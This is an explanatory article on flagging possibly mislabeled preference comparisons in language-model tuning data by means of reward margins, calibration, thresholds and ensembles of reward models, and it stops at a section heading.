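# Flagging mislabeled preference comparisons from reward margins and training dynamics

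## What is a preference comparison, and what can be wrong with its label?

Developers use preference comparisons to tune a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Each comparison (or pair) consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that records which answer a judge picked. The judge may be a paid annotator, an expert, a user or another language model. The picked answer is called chosen and the other rejected. Large collections hold more than a hundred thousand comparisons, and some of their labels are unreliable. Relabeling everything would cost about as much as the first labeling did, so researchers use cheap statistics from training a model on the data. When such a statistic passes a threshold, they flag the comparison as suspect, though its label may still be correct.

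### From a click to a loss

*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reproduces an example from the public dataset MultiPref. A user asks for five recipes for blue cocktails. One answer starts with the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian, and the other starts with a sentence about how fun it is to make blue drinks. An annotator reads both and clicks on the plainer one, and the label records only that choice.

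Developers collect comparisons in different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowd workers chat with a model, choose the better of two replies at each turn, and continue the conversation from there. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI's contractors instead ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so between 6 and 36, and one misplaced answer can make several of these comparisons wrong.

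In the older of the two common training routes, the comparisons first serve to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the labels. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

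$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The difference $m$ is the reward margin. Training adjusts the network so as to lower the loss, which on one comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the plain cocktail answer 1.2 and the chatty one 0.4, and the annotator picks the plain one. The margin is 0.8, the predicted chance of that pick is 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had meant to pick the plain answer but hit the wrong button, the same scores would give a margin of −0.8, a predicted chance of 31% and a loss of 1.17. A negative margin means that the model's ranking of the two answers contradicts the label. Bai and colleagues checked whether the probabilities computed from such margins are accurate,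 and found that reward models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated, at least on data like their training data.

After training the reward model, developers use it to tune the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

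The newer route drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same reinforcement learning objective, for which the best possible language model $\pi^*$ has a known form. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalizing term $Z(x)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. Solving for the reward gives

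$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the implicit margin of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$:

$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

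Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this quantity in the same loss, $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{DPO}})$. At the first step the trained model is identical to the starting model, so every implicit margin is zero. After that, the margin measures how far the model has shifted toward the chosen answer over the rejected one since training began, so it can be positive even if the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

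The loss gradient has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, which grows as the margin falls. In the cocktail example, the weight is 0.31 for the intended label and 0.69 for the misclick. Training therefore gives the most weight to comparisons whose labels contradict what the model has learned so far. This corrects the model's errors when the labels are right, but pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction when they are wrong.

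### Four conditions under one name

"Noise" in preference labels covers at least four conditions, and only one of them is a mistake in the ordinary sense. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that human choices are a noisy representation of underlying truths. On that assumption, any label that departs from the truth is noise and should be found and corrected.

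The simplest labeling error is a flipped label, which records the opposite of the judgment the annotator would stand by. Xu and colleagues list carelessness, misread instructions and interface faults among the causes, and expect better training and design to reduce them. In Anthropic's procedure, workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while workers trying to provoke bad behavior picked the more harmful one, so anyone who lost track of the task would record the reverse of what they thought.

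In an ambiguous comparison, the two responses are about equally good. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. The margin between them, averaged over ten reward models, was 0.0027. If an annotator has to pick one, the label will look like any other. When people may decline to choose, the ties show how common such pairs are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare pairs of answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without, and 148 of the 821 judgments it retained were ties.

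Annotator disagreement looks the same in the data, but it happens when annotators know what they want and want different things. For example, a second annotator saw the blue cocktails and preferred the chatty answer.

Comparisons can be ambiguous, and people can disagree about them, without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that 60% of the people who might be asked prefer answer A to answer B. If a developer collects one label each on many such comparisons, about four in ten labels will go to B, and each will correctly report what the annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model represents this 60% preference as a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favor. A perfect reward model, one that has learned the population's preferences exactly, would therefore produce a margin of about −0.41 on every comparison where B carries the label. A rule that flags every negative margin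 would flag all of these comparisons, even though none of them is mislabeled.

The margin also doesn't show whether people are nearly indifferent or firmly divided. Ten people who barely care and happen to split six to four produce the same margin as six who firmly want A and four who firmly want B. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents the Bradley-Terry loss as the standard one but criticizes it because a single score per answer can't represent two groups that disagree.

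A label can also faithfully record a preference the developer does not want reinforced. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that led nowhere. They did not check the links, and a reply with links looks better supported. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had the same problem on a larger scale. Its successor, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports that labelers thought the earlier model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Asking more annotators from the same pool will not expose such labels, because they would confirm them. Whether a preference is unwanted depends on what the developer is trying to build, not on anything in the comparison itself.

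These conditions can overlap. When two answers are equally useful, an annotator may well choose by length or tone, and a model trained on that ambiguous comparison then also learns to judge answers by length or tone.

### What the agreement figures measured

Concern about label quality started from two numbers, which Wang and colleagues quote together. The lower is about 63%, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, but it comes from about 320 comparisons, and they suspected an unlucky sample because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

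The other number, 72.6% (give or take 1.5 points), is the rate at which OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other in the study by Ouyang and colleagues. Those labelers judged answers to instructions of all kinds, and summarization made up only about 4% of the prompts. For summarization proper the figures are those of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 77%, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73%. (The 2019 project had reported only 38 to 44% between its authors and its labelers, but there people picked the best of several answers, so chance agreement was far lower and the number does not belong in the same row.)

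An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether labelers make mistakes or have different preferences. If every comparison has one right answer and each labeler independently misses it 16% of the time, two labelers agree about 73% of the time. They also agree about 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but opinion on every comparison splits 84 to 16. Agreement rates of 63% and 73% therefore don't imply that 27 to 37% of labels are wrong.

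In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group of outside annotators labeled the same 209 comparisons, with the option of calling the two responses equally good. The groups agreed on 70% of the comparisons. They preferred opposite responses on only 4.5%, and in the remaining mismatches one group called a tie. In this sample, much of the conflict that a forced choice would record was disagreement about whether either response was better.

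Asking the same person to judge a pair twice shows how consistent individuals are, apart from how much they disagree with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With so few people and judgments, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, the participants agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a related instability in existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompt-and-answer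 pairs they had rated. Some of those gaps may have had good reasons, since the pairs were not identical.

Discussion removes much disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase must come from researchers correcting oversights, which is evidence that some disagreements are due to real errors, but some may come from one researcher deferring to another.

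Agreement rates have hardly changed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 comparisons of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Corrected for chance (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), agreement was highest for law and regulation, at 0.503, and lowest for the arts, at 0.348. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this difference between subjects. A model trained on these labels could exceed 71.4%, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling, because a model that always gives the majority's answer will match individual labels more often than two individuals match each other (84% against 73% in the example of the divided public).

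All these rates come from comparisons that more than one person judged, or that one person judged twice. Ordinary training data seldom include repeated judgments. The summarization project usually bought one label per comparison so that it could afford more comparisons, and Xu and colleagues note that the major public datasets either have a single annotator or merge several votes into one label. Users of such a dataset cannot tell from it whether a second person would have agreed with a label.

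### Labels that come from models

Many recent labels come from language models, a practice that Rafailov and colleagues already described in 2023. On average, these labels can match human judgments fairly well. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), the label derived from a model's scores matched the majority of three human raters on 81.3% of 400 comparisons between replies in conversations about dementia care. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) took three model votes on each pair of grammatical error corrections. Where human annotators reached a consensus, the models' label matched it for 77.4% of pairs with unanimous model votes and 57.9% of pairs with split votes.

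The greater worry is that a model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges picked the answer that drew on the user's personal memories substantially more often than the users did. A model asked directly for its verdict matched the users' choices only 59.6% of the time. In the grammar study, model judges chose full rewrites less often than people did, but that result comes from only about a dozen pairs.

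A lean of this kind repeats across thousands of labels, so it doesn't partly cancel over many comparisons as random misclicks do. A reward model trained on those labels should learn it like any other regularity in the data. The model's margins on the affected comparisons will then be positive, agreeing with labels that no user would endorse.

There is still some reason to think a margin can correct a label. Bai and colleagues compared researchers, crowd workers and reward models on the same 320 comparisons. The largest reward model, trained to predict the crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. It may have averaged away some of the noise in individual labels, but it had also gone through a round of preference training before it saw the crowd workers' data, which may have helped. A margin that contradicts a label therefore carries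 information, but the contradiction could come from a slip, a near tie or a minority's sincere opinion. A preference that the developer would rather not teach may cause no contradiction at all.

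## How does a reward margin flag a comparison, and how strong is that evidence?

To flag comparisons by margin, a developer trains a reward model or uses an existing one to score both answers in every comparison. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The lower the margin, the more suspect the label, so the developer flags every comparison below a threshold. Scoring takes two passes through the model per comparison, which costs far less than a second human judgment.

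The simplest threshold is zero, which flags every comparison where the model ranks the answers opposite to the label. Wang and colleagues instead flagged the tenth of comparisons with the lowest margins, averaged over several models. They considered most of those labels incorrect and reversed all of them. This method flags a tenth of any dataset, even one with no labeling errors.

If every comparison with a negative margin is flagged, the number of flags depends heavily on the model. On comparisons outside its training data, the share flagged is the model's error rate as measured against the labels. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tested several reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Pythia-410M agreed with 59% of the test labels, and a 13-billion-parameter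 Llama model agreed with 72%. Flagging negative margins would therefore flag 41% of the same test set with Pythia and 28% with Llama.

### Four sources of the margin

The easiest margin to obtain comes from a reward model trained on the same data being checked. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label with a negative margin, which came to 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. This method can miss errors because the model can memorize wrong labels. The loss gives the most weight to comparisons that contradict the model, so repeated passes over the data raise the margins of wrong labels too. Once the model has fitted a wrong label, the margin is positive and the comparison is not flagged. A model that still contradicts a quarter of its training labels has not memorized them all, but that fraction doesn't show how many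 wrong labels it has already fitted.

Cross-fitting avoids this by scoring each comparison with a model that never saw its label. For example, the developer can divide the data into four parts, train four models on three parts each, and use each model to score the part left out of its training. This gives every comparison a held-out margin, but it requires four extra training runs, and each model learns from only three quarters of the data.

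The method is older than preference tuning. *Confident Learning* (2019) used a classifier's predicted probabilities to find wrong labels in ImageNet and other well-known datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared four-part cross-fitting with an audit of the finished model on its own training images. It scored each method by the chance that a randomly picked wrong label ranks as more suspect than a randomly picked correct one. The two performed similarly in most settings, with cross-fitting scoring 0.967 to 0.998 and the audit 0.958 to 0.995. On the dataset CIFAR-10H, where 5.2% of labels were wrong, cross-fitting did clearly better (0.981 against 0.900). Its estimate of the error rate was also closer, at 4.1% against the audit's 1.4%. Models classify pictures of everyday objects far more accurately than they predict preferences, so these image results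 are probably an upper limit for preference data.

Held-out scoring doesn't help against errors that recur throughout a dataset, because the model learns the same errors from the data it is trained on. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) suggests how much this may matter. Reviewers checked the labels of all 40,000 test pages in a collection of scanned documents and found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label, which is comparable to flagging every reward margin below zero, found between 23.5% and 38.4% of those labels, depending on the model. Between 38.3% and 53.3% of the flags were right. The model's prediction therefore matched most of the wrong or doubtful labels. One plausible reason is that the training pages contained the same kinds of mistake.

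An outside reward model, trained by another developer on other data, needs no further training and hasn't memorized the labels being checked. But its scores also reflect that developer's preferences. If its training data favored long, heavily formatted answers, its scores will conflict with the labels of annotators who sincerely preferred short ones, and a negative margin will then reflect a difference between two labeling policies rather than a labeling error. The model may also be less independent than it appears, because developers often train public reward models on the same public datasets that others later want to check.

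DPO produces the implicit margin as part of training. This is usually a same-data margin, so it has the same memorization problem. It also depends on the starting model, so two developers who tune different models on the same comparisons will get different margins. The size of a margin also means little by itself. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared implicit margins with the score differences recorded in a public dataset. The margins from one of their DPO variants put comparisons in roughly the right order of strength but did not grow in proportion to the recorded differences.

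The scale of the margins also changes during training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that margins spread out as the model sharpens, so a fixed negative threshold flags more and more comparisons. They therefore divide each margin by a robust standard deviation, 1.4826 times the median distance from the median margin, and apply the threshold to the result. They don't recenter the margins, so a negative value still means that the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

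### The chance that the label was flipped

Suppose the annotators' own judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them exactly. Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the chance that an annotator prefers the answer labeled chosen, and let $e$ be the flip rate, the share of labels that are flipped. The label on file can come about in two ways. Either the annotator preferred that answer and nothing went wrong, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or the annotator preferred the other answer and the label came out reversed, which has probability $e(1-p)$. The chance of a flip, given the margin, is therefore

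$$P(\text{flipped} \mid m) = \frac{e(1-p)}{(1-e)\,p + e(1-p)}$$

Since $(1-p)/p = \exp(-m)$, the same result is simpler as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{flipped} \mid m)}{P(\text{not flipped} \mid m)} = \frac{e}{1-e} \cdot \exp(-m)$$

Each point the margin falls below zero multiplies the odds that the label is flipped by about 2.7, starting from the odds before anyone looked at the comparison.

| Margin | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% |
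|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| −1 | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| −2 | 28% | 45% | 65% |
| −4 | 74% | 86% | 93% |

At a margin of zero, the formula gives the flip rate itself, so a near tie is almost no evidence of a flip. With a flip rate of 10%, the margin must be below about −2.2 for a flip to be more likely than a correct label. In the previous section's example, where 60% of people prefer answer A, every label for B has a margin of −0.41. At the same flip rate, 14% of those labels are flips and the other 86% are correctly recorded minority opinions.

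Luo and colleagues prove that a single label sets a hard limit here. If a flipped and a correct label are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knew the true margin would misjudge a comparison with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|m|)}$$

This is 50% at a margin of zero, 12% at 2 in either direction, and under 2% at 4. Identifying every flip in a dataset without a mistake would require true margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons that logarithm is about 11.5, and margins that large would mean near-unanimous preferences on every prompt. Collecting a second label on the same comparison can overcome this limit, which improving the reward model cannot do.

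### What miscalibration does to these numbers

The formula holds only if the scores are calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, among all comparisons where the model gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time. Reward models have little need for calibration in ordinary use. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Doubling every score preserves that order but changes a margin of −2 to −4. With a flip rate of 10%, this raises the computed chance of a flip from 45% to 86%.

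Errors of this size do occur. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and found 26.7 percentage points for a baseline model and 5.2 for the best of its own models. That model was also the most accurate, at 91% against 70% for the baseline. Thies and colleagues likewise found that calibration tends to improve with benchmark accuracy, but not always, so a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee good calibration.

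Flipped labels distort the scale in the opposite direction, because the reward model learns from them too. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, even a unanimous preference appears in the data as only 90% agreement, so a model that matched the recorded labels perfectly would never produce a margin beyond 2.2 in either direction. If such a model gives a recorded label probability $q$ and the flip rate is $e$, the label's probability without flips is $p = (q-e)/(1-2e)$. A margin of −2 then corresponds to $q = 0.119$ and $p = 0.024$, and the chance of a flip is 82%, compared with 45% if the model were calibrated to people's judgments instead of the recorded labels.

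*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows this shrinkage in practice. It trained reward models on versions of HH-RLHF with between 0 and 50% of the labels swapped at random. The average margin fell steadily as the share of swaps rose, while the accuracy of DeBERTa, the smaller model, stayed above 61% up to 30% swaps. If a reward model is trained on the suspect data, a fixed cutoff such as −2 may therefore flag fewer comparisons when the dataset has more wrong labels.

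The usual correction is Platt scaling, which fits two constants $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a \cdot m + b)$ matches observed accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) fitted them on half of a benchmark's comparisons and tested the result on the other half. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applied a similar correction to language models that score answers. It chose a slope so that the logistic function of the score difference matched how often the models agreed with human votes. The fit excluded comparisons that either the person or the model called a tie, because a tie has no winner to agree on.

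Either repair needs labels that the developer trusts. Fitting the constants to the suspect labels would only calibrate the model to their errors. A single slope can also be right on average but wrong for every group within the data. Thies and colleagues give the example of a 30% rain forecast for two kinds of days. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecast looks perfectly calibrated when the days are pooled. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about poems and underconfident about code, and the flags would then be concentrated on poems.

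### Choosing a threshold

A developer who flags comparisons in bulk needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that mark flipped labels, and the recall, which is the share of flipped labels that are flagged. Suppose 10% of 10,000 comparisons have flipped labels, and 80% of the flipped labels and 20% of the correct ones have negative margins. Flagging every negative margin then flags 800 flipped labels and 1,800 correct ones, or 26% of the dataset. Recall is 80%, but precision is only 31%, even though the margin separates the two groups quite well. Precision is low because correct labels outnumber flipped ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than true ones.

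Suppose a stricter cut flags 30% of the flipped labels and 2% of the correct ones. It then flags 300 flipped and 180 correct labels, for a precision of about 63%. Recall drops to 30%, leaving 700 flipped labels unflagged.

The better cut depends on what happens to the flagged comparisons. If annotators recheck them, the loose cut finds 800 errors in 2,600 new judgments, roughly one in three. If the developer deletes them, the loose cut leaves 7,400 comparisons, of which 200 (2.7%) are mislabeled, but it also removes 1,800 good ones. Reversing the labels is riskier, because it reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. With the loose cut, reversal would correct 800 labels and spoil 1,800, doubling the number of errors from 1,000 to 2,000. With the strict cut, it would reduce the number only to 880.

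That makes the result in *RLTHF* surprising at first. The researchers reversed every label with a negative margin. Models tuned with DPO on the new labels then beat the starting model more often than models tuned on the original labels did, with win rates of 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% on TL;DR. The researchers infer that reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. But the models could also have improved because labels that agree with one reward model are more consistent and so easier to learn, and many of the reversed pairs may have been near ties, where a wrong label does little harm. *RLTHF* then uses the reversed labels as the truth in all its experiments, so its later accuracy figures partly measure agreement with that reward model.

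Luo and colleagues measured the tradeoff between catching flipped labels and flagging correct ones in a simulation where they knew every flip. They reversed 5 or 10% of the labels, and only on comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. Their own method caught 95% of the flips and flagged 0.8% of the correct labels, with a precision of 91%. Two competing methods caught 99% of the flips, but one flagged 15% of the correct labels, with a precision of 35%, and the other flagged 35%, with a precision of 19%.

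The margins separated the two groups much less well with a real language model. The same researchers took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by GPT-4, and reversed 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random. They tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with their method and used its implicit margins to flag comparisons. The method flagged 30 to 31% of the planted flips and 11 to 13% of the other comparisons. Its precision, the share of flagged comparisons that were planted flips, was between 24 and 50%. Most of that range follows from the flip rate. Flagging 30% of the flips and 12% of the rest gives a precision of 22% if one label in ten is flipped and 52% if three in ten are. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the test counts a flagged label that was already wrong in UltraFeedback as a false alarm. Given such uncertain flags, the method lowers the weight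 of suspected comparisons and doesn't reverse them.

### Near ties and strong contradictions

Margins of −0.1 and −4 call for different treatment, even though both fall below a cutoff at zero. The comparison at −0.1 is most likely ambiguous, and correcting its label would change little. At −4, the model predicts that fewer than 2% of annotators would choose as this one did, so a flipped label is a serious possibility.

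The boundary of the near-tie zone need not be a guess if annotators can say how strongly they prefer an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on graded judgments such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Along with the scores, training learns a set of thresholds on the score difference $s$. The band between the two innermost thresholds, $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$, stands for answers that are approximately equal, and the chance of that verdict is

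$$P(\text{about equal}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{-1} - s)$$

With thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the chance is 24% when the scores are equal and 5% when they differ by 3. A developer could treat margins between the thresholds as ambiguous and look for flipped labels only well below the lower threshold. On held-out comparisons, these models predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time.

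Without graded labels, a small margin may reflect the model's weakness more than the closeness of the answers. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 grade how much better the chosen answer was in part of HH-RLHF, and the grades spread over the whole range from negligible to distinct. Their reward models' margins on the same dataset clustered around zero. So some comparisons that look ambiguous from their margins are probably clear to a more capable judge.

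Strongly negative margins don't always come from labeling mistakes either. They can also come from an annotator with unusual tastes, or from a fault in the model, such as failing to notice that a fluent answer is false. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) studied a probe, a small classifier that predicts preferences from a language model's internal activations. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's errors were concentrated on pairs of responses with similar lengths, which the researchers consider the most subjective. They found no consistent pattern in its most confident errors, and keeping only confident predictions improved precision very little. The study tested a probe rather than a full reward model, but its results are a reason not to assume that most comparisons with the most negative margins are mislabeled.

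### Audits of open preference datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored every comparison in five open datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It is the broadest published check of label order with an outside reward model. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen answer scored higher in only 70 to 80% of comparisons. TuluDPO has 272,898 comparisons, so a reward-margin cutoff of zero would flag at least 54,000 of them.

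Djuhera and colleagues describe these comparisons as misaligned and suggest that some labels are arbitrary. The way the datasets were built points to arbitrary labels more than to widespread mistakes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers the same score, which left the choice between them to chance. For HelpSteer, the researchers derived the labels themselves from average ratings of qualities that included complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness and correctness, so nobody had necessarily preferred the answer with the higher average. HelpSteer's margins are also close to zero, so many of its contradictions are near ties.

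A contradiction rate of 20 to 30% is not enough to determine the flip rate. In the worked example above, a flip rate of 10% produced a contradiction rate of 26%. If people split three to one on every comparison, the contradiction rate would be 25% with no flips.

The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, showed fewer contradictions. Its creator made each rejected answer by inserting bugs into working code, so the correct order is known. FsfairX agrees more often where the labels are most reliable, which supports the method. But the test is confounded because only the working version has explanatory comments, so a model could pick the right answer without noticing the bug.

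FsfairX was not fully independent of the data either, because its training set included UltraFeedback, a substantial part of which is also in TuluDPO. On those shared comparisons, the margins were close to same-data margins, and memorization may have hidden some errors. As a check, Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork, and found a similar overall distribution of margins, though with more extreme negative values. Similar distributions don't show that the two models gave negative margins to the same comparisons. Each model could flag a quarter of a dataset with little overlap between them.

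The sign of the margin was still useful for filtering. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, dropping every comparison with a negative margin raised the average benchmark scores of two tuned models by less than a point. Keeping only the comparisons with the largest margins lowered the scores, one of several conflicting findings about margin size. The gain from dropping negative margins is only modest evidence that the dropped labels were worse than average, because it is small and there were no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. It also doesn't show how many of the dropped labels were wrong.

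## What does disagreement among several reward models add?

A margin from one reward model depends partly on chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several scoring layers on top of one 2-billion-parameter language model, using the same preference data. The layers still disagreed about comparisons from RewardBench, which the paper attributes to limited data and randomness in training. A developer who flags comparisons with a single model can't tell which flags another training run would reproduce, but training several models (an ensemble) gives some indication.

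### The mean margin and the spread

If $M$ reward models give a comparison the margins $m_1, \dots, m_M$, the mean margin and the ensemble spread are

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(m_j-\bar m)^2}$$

The mean takes the place of the single margin as the basis for flagging. The spread is the standard deviation of the margins, so it is small when the models give similar margins. Four invented comparisons, each scored by three models, show what the two numbers can separate:

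| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by all | −3.5 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −3.2 | 0.24 |
| One outlier | −7.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −2.3 | 3.33 |
| Split | −4.0 | −0.3 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 3.27 |
| Near tie | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

A cutoff of −2 on the mean flags the top two rows. In the first, every model predicts that fewer than 6% of annotators would pick the chosen answer. In the second, a single model causes the flag, while the other two predict almost a tie. The spread across models distinguishes these two rows. It also distinguishes the split comparison from the near tie, which have the same mean.

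Averaging margins works better than averaging raw scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if a model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt, so different models may settle on different constants. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the constant. It doesn't remove differences in scale, so a model whose margins are all 20% larger than the others' increases the spread between models without ranking any pair of answers differently.

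### Ten models trained on the same comparisons

Sorting preference labels with an ensemble goes back to Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. Each started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and a tenth of the roughly 170,000 comparisons were held back for validation. The training runs differed only in the order of the comparisons. About 25% of the training comparisons had a negative mean margin, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

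Among their published examples, the one with the most clearly contradicted label has a mean margin of −5.86 and a spread of 0.75. A user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen answer amounts to "That's a tough one", while the rejected one explains several study methods. With ten models, no single margin can lie more than three spreads from the mean, so every model must have given this comparison a margin below −3.6. At the other extreme, a refusal to reveal a singer's home address was chosen over an answer that supplied one. That comparison has a mean of 9.16 and a spread of 0.99. The comparison between the two near-identical replies about a running routine has a mean close to zero and a spread of only 0.22.

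These three spreads follow the pattern in the whole training set. When Wang and colleagues sorted it by mean margin into 20 groups, the spread was lowest in the middle and rose toward both ends. The ambiguous comparisons therefore had the least spread, and a developer who picked out high spreads to find ambiguity would have found mostly strong preferences and strong contradictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble agreeing on these high-spread comparisons, but differences in scale between the models would produce the same U-shape. If three models multiply a common margin by 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the spread is 0.82 when that margin is 5 and 0.02 when it is 0.1. Dividing the spread by the size of the mean corrects for these scale differences. The ratio is 0.13 for the study question and 0.11 for the home address, but about 80 for the running routine, where the models may not have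 agreed on the sign.

To see whether the mean margin tracks label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the validation comparisons, which the reward models had not seen in training. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest means, 54.4% of those with means near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest means. The lowest 500 are only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% figure doesn't apply to the full quarter of the data with negative means.

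They then divided the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each:

| Training data, ranked by mean margin | Accuracy on validation labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest two tenths | Worse than guessing |
| Next two tenths | About 50% |
| Remaining six tenths | Clearly better than guessing |

Training on the tenth of comparisons with the highest mean margin did not produce the best model. The training loss fell quickly to zero, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned surface patterns. When they reversed the labels in the lowest two tenths and trained again, accuracy on the validation set improved substantially. They concluded that the mean margin identifies incorrect labels and that even incorrect labels hold usable information.

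Finally, they trained reward models on the full dataset with suspect labels either reversed or softened, meaning that the recorded choice was treated as only probably right. Language models tuned with these reward models moved away from their starting point steadily, whereas those tuned with the ordinary reward model drifted abruptly late in training. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 also preferred the steadier models' answers by a clear margin, but the gain was smaller on ordinary requests for help.

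### What agreement with GPT-4 can prove

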